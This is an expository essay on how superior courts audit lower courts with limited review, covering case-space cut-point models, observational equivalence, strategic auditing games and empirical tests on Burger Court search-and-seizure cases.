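# Why observing outcomes can fail to reveal whether a subordinate complies with its principal's preferences

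## What a superior can see, and why one outcome fits many rules

Governments, courts and firms delegate much of their work. A superior, the party whose preferences should govern, leaves most decisions to a subordinate and reviews some of them to check whether the subordinate is acting as the superior would wish. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One difficulty can limit what the superior learns from this review: a decision it approves of may come from a subordinate who follows its preferences, or from one whose different preferences happen to lead to the same result in that case. Political scientists and legal scholars have worked out this difficulty most fully for courts, where judges both decide who wins and state a rule, and where higher judges review only a small fraction of lower judges' decisions.

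*Rule Creation in a Political Hierarchy* (Carrubba and Clark, 2012) uses search and seizure as its running example. Suppose police officers with no warrant and no good ground for suspicion break down the door of a house, ransack it and find drugs. The defendant asks the court to exclude the drugs, which means barring the prosecution from using them as evidence, and the court does so. A judge who distrusts almost every police search would reach that result, and so would one who gives the police a great deal of room and objects only when they ransack a home. A higher court that sees the exclusion and agrees with it still cannot tell which kind of judge made the decision. As Carrubba and Clark write, "Many rules may lead to the same disposition of any given case."

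### Cases, rules and the conflict region

The formal models reduce such a case to a point on a line. The approach, known as the case-space model, goes back to Kornhauser (1992), in *Modeling collegial courts I*, and to a companion paper of the same year. Cameron and Kornhauser (2017), in *What Courts Do ... And How To Model It*, set out its parts. The case facts are a number, x: how intrusive a search was, how fast a car was going, how much care a manufacturer took. The disposition is the yes-or-no outcome, here 1 for excluding the evidence and 0 for admitting it. A court has to give one or the other, since it cannot declare a tie. A rule assigns a disposition to every case that could arise, including all those that never have. The simplest kind has a single cut-point, y:

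r(x; y) = 1 if x ≥ y, and 0 otherwise.

A cut-point works like a speed limit. In search cases, a low cut-point is strict on the police, because even mild intrusions fall on the "exclude" side, and a high one is lenient. Carrubba and Clark give two historical examples. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court chose a rule that admitted evidence from warrantless wiretaps. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), it lowered the cut-point so that such evidence was excluded. The two rules give different outcomes for warrantless wiretaps, but both would exclude the drugs from the ransacked house.

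Suppose a superior's cut-point is 4 and a subordinate's is 6. Both would admit the evidence below 4 and exclude it from 6 upwards. They want different dispositions only between 4 and 6, which is the conflict region. No case outside this region will reveal their disagreement about the law, however strong it is.

Cameron and Kornhauser acknowledge that placing cases on a single line is a simplification. Whether a driver took reasonable care depends on the traffic, the road and the weather as well as the speed, and two people who hear the same evidence may find different facts in it. The basic structure still holds when cases vary along more dimensions. In one of their examples, a diagonal line divides cases in a square with sides of length 1, and a rival rule shifts the line down by a quarter. If cases are spread evenly over the square, the two rules disagree in about 22 percent of them and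 agree in the rest. Cameron and Kornhauser also extend the model beyond judges to officials who assess applications or enforce regulations, and to teachers who grade exams.

Compliance can mean two things. Outcome compliance means deciding a case as the superior would have decided it on the same facts. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008) reports that David Klein and Robert Hume measured this in a 2003 study of search cases by checking whether each court of appeals had ruled in the direction expected of the Supreme Court, and counted 21 percent of the decisions as noncompliant. Rule compliance means applying the rule the superior prefers, so that future cases also come out as it wishes. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) describes a similar idea, conformity to a legal doctrine, in which the lower court accepts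 the higher court's grouping of cases and treats each case as its group requires.

Either kind of compliance can occur without the other. The judge with cut-point 6 who excludes the drugs from the ransacked house complies in outcome but would disagree with the superior about a search of intrusiveness 5. A judge who applies cut-point 4 but misreads a search of intrusiveness 4.2 as 3.8 complies with the rule but gets the outcome wrong. The superior has reason to care more about the rule when decisions bind later ones. Kastellec (2017), in *The Judicial Hierarchy*, notes that a federal court of appeals must follow the earlier precedents of its own circuit, the region it serves, so a rule adopted in one case settles many later ones. McNollgast, the joint pseudonym of three scholars, opens *Politics and the Courts* by quoting the view that an opinion's doctrinal content is "only tenuously related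 to which party won the case."

### The courts behind the models

The federal courts of the United States have three main layers. The 94 district courts at the bottom hold trials, determine the facts and apply the law to them. Above them, 13 courts of appeals decide whether the court or agency below applied the law correctly, and the Supreme Court is at the top, as the U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* explains. In most of the models, the Supreme Court is the superior and a court of appeals is the subordinate.

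The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. A party that lost in a lower court petitions for a writ of certiorari, which orders that court to send up the record of the case. Four of the nine justices must vote to take the case, according to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, translates the Latin word "certiorari" as "to be more fully informed." This is very close to what review means in the models, where the superior spends time and effort, k, to learn the case facts and can then replace the decision.

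The Supreme Court can review only a small share of lower-court decisions. In the term that began in October 2024, litigants filed 3,856 cases with the Court and the justices heard argument in 73, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). In the 2025 fiscal year, the district courts received 303,563 civil cases and 79,029 criminal defendants. The 73 argued cases equal about 0.02 percent of those district court filings, the same share that Carrubba and Clark gave in 2012, and some of the 73 will have come from state courts.

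When the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, the lower court's decision stands, but the refusal is not a judgment on the merits, as the Heritage Foundation's *Supreme Court 101* stresses. An observer therefore cannot count unreviewed decisions as compliant. The Court also lacks tools that an employer might use to make up for limited supervision. Cameron and colleagues point out that it cannot promote, demote or dismiss lower-court judges, or change their pay.

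### What the superior does not know

Game theorists use "type" for whatever one player does not know about another's situation. In this subject it can mean three different things, and writers make faulty arguments when they shift between them.

Often the lower court's private information, or "type", is the facts of the case. Both Cameron and colleagues and Carrubba and Clark assume that the higher court knows which rule the lower court prefers but not the facts of the particular search. Carrubba and Clark argue that judges work alongside one another for years and publish their rulings, whereas the details of a case stay obscure until somebody studies the record. This argument is persuasive for a Supreme Court facing 13 courts of appeals, but it would be less so for a superior with thousands of subordinates, or with new ones.

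The type can also be the subordinate's preferred rule. The superior may know exactly how intrusive a search was but not whether the judge below sets the limit at 4 or at 6.

The type can also be a motive. A judge may follow the superior's rule because she agrees with it, because she thinks obedience is her duty, or because she finds reversal embarrassing. These motives all produce the same decisions while the threat of reversal lasts, but may produce different ones if it goes away. Wrong decisions can also have more than one explanation. Kastellec describes two schools of research on judicial hierarchy. In "team" models, all judges want the same outcomes and errors are honest mistakes made on poor information, whereas in "agency" models, errors occur when a judge deliberately applies her own rule. If a judge wrongly admits evidence, the decision alone doesn't show which kind of error she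 made.

### When an outcome moves beliefs

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact. For two types A and B, and any outcome the superior observes,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(outcome | A) / P(outcome | B).

The fraction at the end compares how probable the outcome is under each type. The superior's beliefs change if those probabilities differ, but not if they are equal, because the fraction is then 1.

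Suppose a subordinate's type is the rule it prefers. The superior's own cut-point is 4, and the superior thinks the subordinate's is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The subordinate first excludes evidence from a search of intrusiveness 8. Both types would do that, so the odds remain even. The next search has intrusiveness 5. A subordinate with a cut-point of 4 would exclude the evidence and one with a cut-point of 6 would admit it, so this decision reveals the subordinate's type.

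Two types of subordinate are observationally equivalent when every visible event is equally likely under both. More evidence of the same kind then never helps to tell them apart. A superior that sees a thousand cases, all with facts of 8 or above, ends with the same beliefs about the subordinate's type that it began with. The same problem arises when comparing theories. To learn whether judges comply out of duty or fear, a researcher needs an event that is more likely under one explanation than the other, and a high rate of compliance may not be such an event.

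### Ten random cases

Outcomes can be more informative when the superior sees the case facts and the subordinate applies its own rule regardless of who is watching. Suppose that case facts fall evenly between 0 and 10, and that the superior's cut-point is 4 and the subordinate's is 6. The conflict region then covers a fifth of the range, so the two agree on a random case with probability 0.8, and on ten random cases in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A superior who started with even odds that the subordinate's cut-point was 4 or 6 would, after ten agreements, put the chance that it is 6 at just under 10 percent.

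A subordinate closer to the superior is much harder to catch.

| Subordinate's cut-point (superior's is 4) | Share of cases in conflict | Chance that ten random cases all agree | Cases needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 4.5 | 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 4.1 | 1% | 90% | 299 |

With a cut-point of 4.5, ten straight agreements are more likely than not, and they lower the superior's suspicion only from 50 percent to about 37 percent. The deviations that go undetected longest do the least damage per case, but they can add up on a large docket. The courts of appeals received 41,824 filings in the 2025 fiscal year, and five percent of a docket that size is about 2,000 decisions.

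Given time, though, the superior will find out, and can even locate the subordinate's rule. An exclusion at 8 shows that the subordinate's cut-point is no higher than 8, and an admission at 3 shows that it is above 3. Each further case between those bounds narrows the range. After ten random cases, the range around a cut-point of 6 is on average about 1.8 units wide, and after a hundred it is about 0.2. Under these conditions, a long enough record of outcomes substitutes for a stated rule, at least for the kinds of case that arise.

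A loyal subordinate who errs in 5 percent of cases disagrees with the superior exactly as often as a disloyal one who applies a cut-point of 4.5 without error, so the superior cannot tell them apart by counting disagreements. The superior can instead look at where the disagreements occur. The disloyal subordinate's all lie between 4 and 4.5 and all result in admission, while careless mistakes would occur anywhere and in both directions. If the mistakes cluster in close cases, as they tend to, the superior has only the direction of the disagreements to go on and will need to see many more of them.

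Outcomes are enough to show whether a subordinate complies when the superior can see the facts, the cases are random, and the subordinate ignores the prospect of review. The Supreme Court does not fully meet any of these conditions.

### When the facts are hidden

Without the facts, the superior sees only a string of admissions and exclusions. It can no longer pick out the case at 5 that would have settled the question, and can judge only by the rate of exclusion. With facts spread evenly from 0 to 10, a loyal subordinate, with cut-point 4, excludes evidence 60 percent of the time, and one with cut-point 6 does so 40 percent of the time. A single exclusion raises the superior's belief that the subordinate is loyal from 50 to 60 percent, while a single visible case in the conflict region would have moved it to 0 or 100. Ten cases are a weak test, because a subordinate with cut-point 6 will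 match or exceed the loyal type's average of six exclusions about one time in six.

With enough outcomes, the superior could still detect noncompliance if it knew how the cases were distributed, but often it does not. In a district where the police are rougher, intrusiveness might run evenly from 2 to 12. A subordinate there with cut-point 6 excludes the evidence 60 percent of the time, the same rate as a loyal subordinate in the milder district. If the superior does not know which district it is looking at, the two subordinates are observationally equivalent, and no number of outcomes will distinguish them. Real courts have partial information about each case, because anyone can see whether police searched a car or a home, but judging whether they had good cause takes a careful reading of the testimony.

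### When the cases are not random

Seeing the facts of a case is of little use to a superior if the cases it reviews are unrepresentative. A superior with limited time will look where it expects trouble. Suppose it picks ten cases, all from the conflict region, and reverses every one. Judging by those cases, the subordinate is always wrong, when it is actually wrong in one case in five. Kastellec and Lax find a similar gap in real reversal rates. Over the twentieth century, the courts of appeals reversed roughly 30 percent of the decisions in their published cases, while the Supreme Court reversed around 60 percent of the cases it heard. Kastellec and Lax think it more likely that the justices choose cases in order to reverse them, while appeals judges hear many routine cases, than that the justices are simply more willing to reverse.

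To see how much this matters, Kastellec and Lax ran simulations on data from search cases. They fixed the Supreme Court's true preferences, let it select cases by various strategies, and compared those preferences with what a researcher would infer from the selected cases alone. The errors ranged from moderate to severe. Before the justices can choose a case, the parties must fail to settle, the loser must think an appeal worth the money, and a party must then petition the Court. Each of these steps can also skew the sample in its own way.

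Selection can hide disobedience as easily as exaggerate it. If every case that reaches the superior lies below 4 or above 6, the two rules agree on all of them, and the record shows no disobedience whichever rule the subordinate holds. This could happen without anyone intending it, because, as Cameron and Kornhauser observe, people adjust their conduct to what courts do, and so a rule changes which cases arise. If police take the superior's line at 4 seriously, they will stop making searches between 4 and 6, and the conflict region will contain no cases. If they discover that the judges below admit anything short of 6, they have no reason to hold back, and cases will arise in that region. The subordinate's preferences are the same in both situations, but outcomes would reveal them only in the second.

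### When the subordinate expects review

A subordinate can break the remaining condition on purpose. Carrubba and Clark use as a benchmark a lower court that does not care what happens after it rules, and so always picks its preferred rule. Suppose instead that the subordinate with cut-point 6 dislikes being reversed and knows which cases the superior will examine. It applies cut-point 4 in those cases and 6 in all the others, where it still departs from the superior a fifth of the time. The probability of ten agreements in the reviewed cases rises from 11 percent to 100 percent, and the probability of a thousand is also 100 percent. Even if the reviewed cases are a random sample and the superior sees every fact in them, they give no indication of how the subordinate decides the rest.

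Game theorists say that types separate when they choose different visible actions, which lets an observer infer the type from the action, and pool when they choose the same one. If a search has intrusiveness 5, subordinates with cut-points 4 and 6 separate when each follows its own rule, but they pool by both excluding the evidence if the lenient one fears reversal.

The models predict which will happen by finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, given what the player believes, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose the superior is sure to see the facts of the search at 5 and will overturn an admission. The lenient subordinate gains nothing by admitting the evidence, since the evidence will be excluded anyway and the subordinate will also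 be reversed. So it excludes, as the loyal one does. Because both types exclude, the superior must not change its beliefs about the subordinate's loyalty when it sees an exclusion. If it took the exclusion as a sign of loyalty, its beliefs would not follow from the strategies, and the equilibrium would fail.

The qualification "wherever it applies" is needed because Bayes' rule does not apply to actions that no type ever takes. If both types always exclude at 5, an admission there has probability zero. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the theorist has to specify the superior's beliefs in some other way. This problem never arises in the game that Cameron and colleagues analyse, because the hidden facts can always be extreme enough to make either disposition the natural one.

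Cameron and colleagues point out that a lower court that follows doctrine would like to tell the higher court that review is unnecessary. But if some decision conveyed this and spared a court from review, courts that flout doctrine would have every reason to issue the same decision, and it would no longer be credible. A disposition also conveys limited information because the facts can fall anywhere along a line, while the court has only two possible answers, so many different cases must receive the same answer. In the most informative equilibrium of their game, a partial pooling equilibrium, the higher court learns something from a decision to "exclude" but never as much as the lower court knows.

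## Auditing when only the outcome and some of the facts are visible

A higher court deciding whether to review a search case usually knows who won and some of the facts, such as where the search took place, but not whether the police had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for suspicion. Cameron and colleagues built their model around this mix of visible and hidden facts. In the model, the superior also knows which way the subordinate leans and can spend resources to learn the hidden facts.

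### The game

The true intrusiveness of a search, x, is the sum of two parts:

x = v + t.

Both courts see the visible part, v, from the start. The hidden part, t, can raise or lower the total. Both courts know how likely each value of t is, but at first only the lower court learns the actual value.

The lower court has cut-point L, the higher court has cut-point H, and each wants the evidence excluded when x is at or above its own cut-point. Cameron and colleagues work through the case in which L is below H, so the lower court is stricter with the police than the higher court, or more liberal in the American sense. This is the reverse of the earlier example with cut-points 4 and 6, and the results for a more conservative lower court are a mirror image. In the conflict region, from L up to H, the lower court wants to exclude the evidence and the higher court wants to admit it.

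The lower court moves first. It learns v and t and either admits or excludes the evidence. The higher court sees v and the disposition but not t. It can leave the decision alone, or it can audit, which lowers its utility by k and reveals t, and then affirm or reverse as its own rule requires.

Each court gets 0 if the case ends as its own rule requires and −1 if it does not. The higher court also loses k, a number between 0 and 1, whenever it reviews a case, and the lower court also loses ε whenever it is reversed. Both losses are in units of one wrongly decided case, so k = 1/2 means that a review is half as bad for the higher court as letting a wrong outcome stand.

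Some of these assumptions are questionable. The loss ε represents a judge's dislike of reversal, but Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, found that appeals judges complied no more often in cases the Supreme Court was more likely to review. The model also treats the Supreme Court as one person, although the votes of only four of its nine justices are needed to take a case. Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, adds this rule.

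### Signals and indices

The visible facts and the disposition both help the higher court guess at x, but the lower court controls only the disposition. In a 1970 book on international relations, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which the sender can manipulate, from indices, which the sender cannot. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) applies these terms to hiring. Education is a signal because a job applicant can choose to get more of it, while age is an index because the applicant can't control it.

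In the court model, "admit" and "exclude" are signals. The visible facts are an index, and so is the lower court's known leaning.

Spence also showed that education is an informative signal of ability only if abler applicants can acquire it more easily, since otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount. Review creates a similar difference in risk between lower-court decisions. A court that excludes evidence from a search at or above H does not risk reversal, because the higher court would affirm, but a court that excludes evidence in the conflict region does. Without any review, exclusion would be equally safe in both situations, and the lower court would exclude in both.

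### Why the superior believes an admission

If x is below L, both courts want the evidence admitted, and the lower court admits it. If x is at or above H, both want it excluded, and the lower court excludes it. The lower court must choose between following its own rule and avoiding the risk of reversal only when x falls in the conflict region.

The lower court therefore admits evidence only when x is below L, or when x is in the conflict region and the court complies with the higher court's preference. In both cases the higher court also wants the evidence admitted. A review would cost k and change nothing, so the higher court never reviews an admission, however intrusive the search appears from the visible facts.

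An exclusion is ambiguous. The search may have been intrusive enough that both courts would exclude the evidence, or x may be in the conflict region and the lower court followed its own rule against the higher court's wishes.

Cameron and colleagues compare the credibility of an admission to Richard Nixon's visit to China. When a committed anti-communist decides to deal with a communist government, people who share his suspicions can conclude that there must be good reasons for it. Cameron and colleagues credit the general idea to Calvert, whose 1985 article *The Value of Biased Information* showed that a rational decision maker who must rely on imperfect advice may do well to seek it from a biased source. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers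 in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation would not.

The court model gives a superior less reason to want a biased subordinate than Calvert's model does, because Calvert's advisers are imperfect but the lower court never makes a mistake about the facts. If the lower court shared the superior's cut-point, H, the superior could believe every ruling and would never need to review one, whereas it can believe a biased court only when the court rules in one particular direction.

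Even a fully credible admission establishes only outcome compliance. The higher court learns that x is below H, so the outcome in this case is correct. The admission does not show that the lower court has adopted H as its rule, because a court applying L also admits everything below L.

### Why the superior reviews exclusions at random

Suppose the higher court reviews exclusions with probability r. In the conflict region, a lower court that admits the evidence gets −1 for certain, because the case ends in the way it thinks wrong. If it excludes, it gets 0 when no review follows and −1 − ε when one does, which averages −r(1 + ε). The two choices are equally good when

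r = 1/(1 + ε).

If review is more likely than this, the lower court gives way throughout the conflict region. If review is less likely, it excludes throughout.

If conflict cases are common enough, the higher court can't settle on reviewing every exclusion or reviewing none. If it reviewed every exclusion, the lower court would exclude only when both courts favored exclusion, and every review would be wasted. If it reviewed none, the lower court would exclude in every conflict case, and the higher court would then want to start reviewing. In equilibrium, both courts act unpredictably, using what game theorists call mixed strategies.

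The lower court's behaviour has to leave the higher court with no preference between reviewing and not reviewing. Given the visible facts, let C be the probability that x is in the conflict region, A the probability that x is at or above H, and s the probability that the lower court excludes in a conflict case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an exclusion is non-compliant is sC/(sC + A). Leaving the exclusion alone costs the higher court that probability times 1, and reviewing it costs k. The two are equal when

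s = [k/(1 − k)] × (A/C).

As the visible facts become more intrusive, A grows relative to C, and an exclusion becomes more believable. Above some threshold, non-compliant exclusions would make up a share of all exclusions smaller than k even if the lower court excluded in every conflict case. Review is then no longer worthwhile, and the lower court can apply its own rule freely. If k is high enough, that share may be below k at every level of v, and the higher court then reviews nothing. Cameron and colleagues suggest that this has more or less happened in admiralty law, a technical field that once supplied a substantial part of the Supreme Court's caseload but now rarely reaches it.

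### A worked example

In the paper's example, L = 0, H = 1, k = ε = 1/2, and t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The review probability is then 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. With k = 1/2, the threshold is the value of v at which A and C are equal, about 0.69. The higher court reviews two-thirds of exclusions when v is below the threshold and none when v is above it.

Out of a thousand cases with v = 0.3, x is below 0 in about 382, and the lower court admits the evidence. In 242, x is 1 or more, and the court excludes it. The other 376 are in the conflict region. If the lower court excluded the evidence in all 376, 61 percent of its exclusions would be non-compliant, and the higher court would review every exclusion. So the lower court excludes the evidence in only 242 of the conflict cases, or 64 percent, and complies in the other 134 by admitting it. The non-compliant share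 of its 484 exclusions is then exactly half, the value of k.

The higher court reviews about 323 of these exclusions, reversing half and affirming half. The remaining 161 exclusions stand without review, and about 81 of them are non-compliant.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of v shows where disobedience persists. The last column gives the number of cases that end in exclusion even though the superior's rule calls for admission.

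| Visible intrusiveness, v | Cases in the conflict region | Chance the lower court excludes in a conflict case | Chance of review after an exclusion | All cases that end in a wrong exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14% | 17% | 2/3 | 1% |
| 0 | 34% | 46% | 2/3 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 64% | 2/3 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 90% | 2/3 | 11% |
| 1 | 34% | 100% | 0 | 34% |
| 2 | 14% | 100% | 0 | 14% |

At the threshold, the share of wrong exclusions rises from about 13 percent to about 38 percent. Much of the remaining disobedience therefore occurs in cases the superior never examines, where the search looks bad enough for exclusion to seem reasonable.

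### Why some disobedience survives

Without the power of review, the higher court would get 376 wrong exclusions in the thousand cases with v = 0.3. With review, it gets 81, and its 323 reviews add a loss equal to another 161 wrong outcomes, so its total loss falls from 376 to 242. All of this gain comes from the 134 conflict cases in which the lower court gives way. Correcting errors adds nothing to the gain, since each review adds 1/2 to the loss and has a one-in-two chance of correcting an error worth 1.

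The higher court would do much better if it could bind itself in advance to reviewing slightly more than two-thirds of exclusions. The lower court would then comply in all 376 conflict cases, and every outcome would be right. The only loss would come from about 161 reviews, which together are as bad for the higher court as 81 wrong outcomes. But if every exclusion were compliant, the higher court would have no reason to carry out any particular review. The lower court would realise this and start excluding in conflict cases again. Without a binding commitment, some disobedience therefore has to remain in equilibrium to give the higher court a reason to review.

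Making judges more afraid of reversal therefore does not make them more obedient in this model. If ε rises from 1/2 to 1, the higher court reviews only half of the exclusions. The lower court still excludes in 242 conflict cases, and 121 of these exclusions survive, up from 81. The higher court is no better off, because the additional wrong outcomes offset its savings on reviews. Lowering the review cost k from 1/2 to 1/4 does help. The lower court then excludes in only 81 conflict cases, 27 of those exclusions survive, and the threshold rises from 0.69 to about 1.53.

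### Different behaviour that looks the same

The equilibrium determines how often the lower court excludes in the conflict region, but not in which cases. At v = 0.3, it could exclude at random in 64 percent of conflict cases. It could compromise by moving its cut-point from 0 up to about 0.34 and applying the new rule consistently. Perversely, it could also exclude when x is between 0 and about 0.62 and admit when x is between 0.62 and 1. All three strategies produce 484 exclusions in a thousand cases, half of them non-compliant, and the higher court reviews exactly two-thirds of the exclusions. The lower court is indifferent among the strategies because, at that review rate, its expected payoff is −1 in every conflict case whatever it does.

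Cameron and colleagues call such strategies "belief equivalent" and note that they would look the same to an outsider who cannot see t. That outsider could not distinguish a court that faithfully applies a cut-point it has moved about a third of the way towards its superior's rule from a court that follows no rule in the conflict region.

Lower courts with different preferences can also look the same. Below the threshold, the number of non-compliant exclusions is k/(1 − k) times the number of compliant ones, a ratio that does not depend on L. Compare a court whose cut-point is 0 with one whose cut-point is 0.5, in cases with v = −0.5. Each excludes the evidence in about 13 percent of cases, and the higher court reviews two-thirds of those exclusions and reverses half of those it reviews. The rates match because the court at 0 has more conflict cases but excludes the evidence in only 28 percent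 of them, compared with 73 percent for the court at 0.5. The two records start to differ only at v of about −0.07, where the higher court stops reviewing the court whose cut-point is closer to its own.

The reversal rate is a poor measure of obedience because, in the model, the chance that a review ends in reversal is always k, however far apart the two courts are. The Burger Court, the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger, affirmed in 23.3 percent of its search-and-seizure cases. If it had taken all of them for the reasons in the model, k would be about 0.77, and we could learn nothing from the reversal rate about how loyal the lower courts were. In practice, the Court also takes cases for other reasons, such as settling a disagreement between circuits.

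Reviews also reveal the hidden facts of the cases reviewed, which are more useful than a reversal rate. If a court has moved its cut-point to 0.34, none of its reversed exclusions will lie below 0.34, while some will if the court excludes at random. A superior that recorded the facts of the cases it reversed could eventually tell the two courts apart. The model covers only one case, so the superior can't learn this way in it.

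### When a decision against known bias loses its credibility

An admission by a liberal court is credible partly because the higher court reverses only after learning the facts. In practice the Supreme Court can also reverse summarily, without full briefing or oral argument. *Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) adds this option to the model and makes the higher court unsure whether the lower court shares its cut-point or is more liberal.

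Suppose the lower court shares the higher court's cut-point and faces a search just intrusive enough to require exclusion. Excluding the evidence will look suspicious, because a more liberal court would also have excluded it, and the higher court may reverse without learning the facts. To avoid reversal, the lower court may admit the evidence even though both courts would prefer exclusion. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering. Because pandering is possible, an admission may be wrong by the higher court's own rule, so the higher court has reason to review some admissions, though fewer than exclusions.

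Uncertainty about the lower court's preferences is not enough to cause this. In an equilibrium where the higher court never reverses summarily, a loyal court does not risk reversal for a correct exclusion, so it never panders, and admissions remain fully credible.

### Testing the model on the Burger Court

Cameron and colleagues tested their predictions on search-and-seizure decisions by the federal courts of appeals. They drew a random sample of opinions published from 1961 to 1990, taking 40 from each year that had that many. The sample had more than 1,100 cases, but the Supreme Court had reviewed only 18 of them, so they added all the other search-and-seizure cases from the courts of appeals that the Court had reviewed.

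The enlarged sample overstated how often the Court grants review. Granted cases were 5 percent of the appealed cases in the original sample but about 27 percent in the enlarged one. To correct for this, Cameron and colleagues gave each granted case a weight of 0.05/0.27, or about 0.19, and each refused case a weight of 0.95/0.73, or about 1.3.

The test covers only cases from January 1972, when William Rehnquist joined the Court, to September 1986, when Antonin Scalia did. Throughout this period the Court had a stable conservative majority on criminal justice, and most of the appeals panels below it were almost certainly more liberal. This left 273 usable cases in which a party had appealed to the Supreme Court.

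They measured visible intrusiveness with a points system that Segal had estimated in 1984 from the Supreme Court's own search decisions. A home search adds 3.25 points, a car search adds 2.24, and a warrant subtracts 1.93, so a home search with a warrant scores 1.32 before other features are counted. They left out the lower court's finding on probable cause, reasoning that a lower court can use its private knowledge there to steer the result. Segal had found that this finding had no detectable effect on the Supreme Court's decision once it heard a case, as one would expect if the justices judge the facts for themselves.

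Segal estimated the points system from cases the Court had chosen to hear, and Kastellec and Lax's simulations showed that using such cases can distort estimates of the justices' preferences.

The measure of ideology was cruder, and Cameron and colleagues call it "obviously far from perfect". They scored each appeals judge on five background traits: the ideology of the president who appointed the judge, and whether the judge came from the South, was Catholic, had been a prosecutor, and had earlier judicial experience. They weighted the traits by how well each predicted judges' votes. Two judges with the same background get the same score, even if they disagree about police searches. Three judges normally decide an appeal, but using all three scores would have meant dropping more than a third of the cases, so the test uses only the score of the judge who wrote the opinion.

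The results follow the predicted pattern fairly closely.

| Lower court's decision | Predicted chance of review | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | Zero | Near zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded, liberal opinion writer | Positive, falling to zero only if the search is very intrusive | About 50% at every level of intrusiveness |
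| Excluded, more conservative opinion writer | Positive, falling to zero at a lower level of intrusiveness | About 50% for less intrusive searches, about 18% for more intrusive ones |

Cameron and colleagues acknowledge two results that do not fit their model. The model predicts no chance of review after a lower court admits evidence, but the chance rises for the most intrusive searches. They suggest that a few of the lower courts may have been more conservative than the Supreme Court, which would make their admissions the suspect decisions. The model also predicts that the chance of review falls to zero when more conservative judges exclude evidence from intrusive searches, but it falls only to about 18 percent. They suspect that the index misclassified some liberal judges. They add that factors outside the model could also be responsible for both results.

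### How much the test supports the model

The contrast between admissions and exclusions is large and statistically clear, but simpler theories predict it too. A conservative Court that reviewed whatever decisions it disliked would also review exclusions and leave admissions alone, without inferring anything about hidden facts.

The contrast may also reflect who asked for review. When a court excludes evidence, the government loses, and it can choose which defeats to appeal. Cameron and colleagues note that the involvement of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, greatly raises the chance of review, but their test does not control for that involvement.

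The fall from 50 to 18 percent is better evidence for the model, because it depends on the visible facts and the lower court's leaning as well as on the outcome. But it is much less certain. The estimated drop is only 1.7 times its standard error. That is below the usual threshold of about 2, though enough for a one-sided test, which counts only a drop in the predicted direction. The data also don't distinguish a step from a gradual decline. A smooth slope fits them about as well, and the results are similar wherever Cameron and colleagues place the step between 0 and 4 on the intrusiveness scale. The 50 percent figure is also imprecise, with a range of about 23 to 77 percent based on its standard error.

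Later work supports the part of the theory that this test supported least. Black and Owens (2012), in *Consider the Source (and the Message)*, studied 358 petitions from 1986 to 1993, the Court's first eight terms under Chief Justice Rehnquist. They found that justices were less likely to review an unwelcome decision from ideological allies than the same kind of decision from opponents. Dislike of the outcome would not explain that difference, since the outcome is the same in both situations. Kastellec reports that three studies of review within the courts of appeals, where all the judges of a circuit can rehear a case decided by a three-judge panel, also found strong support for strategic auditing.

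## Other ways to use a limited capacity for review

The superior in Cameron and colleagues' model knows which way its subordinate leans, reviews only decisions in that direction, and chooses among them at random. With the same small capacity, a superior could instead announce a margin of error it will tolerate, target the worst offender, let someone else order the reviews, or appoint overseers to do the checking. These designs leave different decisions unexamined, and some work only if the superior keeps promises it would later prefer to break.

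### Careless subordinates and biased ones

Spitzer and Talley (2000), in *Judicial Auditing*, distinguish between checking a decision because the subordinate may be imprecise and checking it because the subordinate may be ideologically biased. They argue that a superior worried about imprecision tends to review and reverse even-handedly, while one worried about bias considers which way the subordinate decided.

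For example, suppose the intrusiveness of searches is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the superior's cut-point is 5. A careless subordinate shares that cut-point but misjudges some close cases, while a biased one judges the facts correctly but applies a cut-point of 4. Each gets ten out of 100 decisions wrong.

| Subordinate | Exclusions | Wrong exclusions | Admissions | Wrong admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
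| Careless, cut-point 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Biased, cut-point 4 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The careless subordinate's exclusions and admissions are equally likely to be wrong, so the superior has no reason to review one before the other. The biased subordinate errs only in its exclusions, one in six of which is wrong. To catch all ten errors, the superior would need 100 reviews of the careless subordinate but only 60 of the biased one. A bias in a known direction therefore takes fewer reviews to police than carelessness that does the same amount of damage.

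An observer can therefore learn something about the superior's worries from its reversals. If it reverses decisions in both directions, it is probably correcting mistakes, and if it reverses them in only one direction, it probably suspects bias. The Burger Court seems to have been worried about bias, since in search cases it reviewed many decisions to exclude evidence and few to admit it.

This inference is unreliable when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose the superior's cut-point is 2, and the careless subordinate still makes five mistakes in each direction. The subordinate now admits the evidence in only 20 cases, so a quarter of its admissions are wrong, compared with about 6 percent of its 80 exclusions. A superior would therefore concentrate on reviewing admissions even if it did not suspect bias.

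One-sided review can also reinforce a mistaken suspicion. If the superior wrongly believes that the careless subordinate in the table is biased and reviews only the subordinate's exclusions, the superior will find five errors, all in the direction it expected, and miss the five wrong admissions. To discover its mistake, it would also have to review some admissions, even though it expects to find no errors there.

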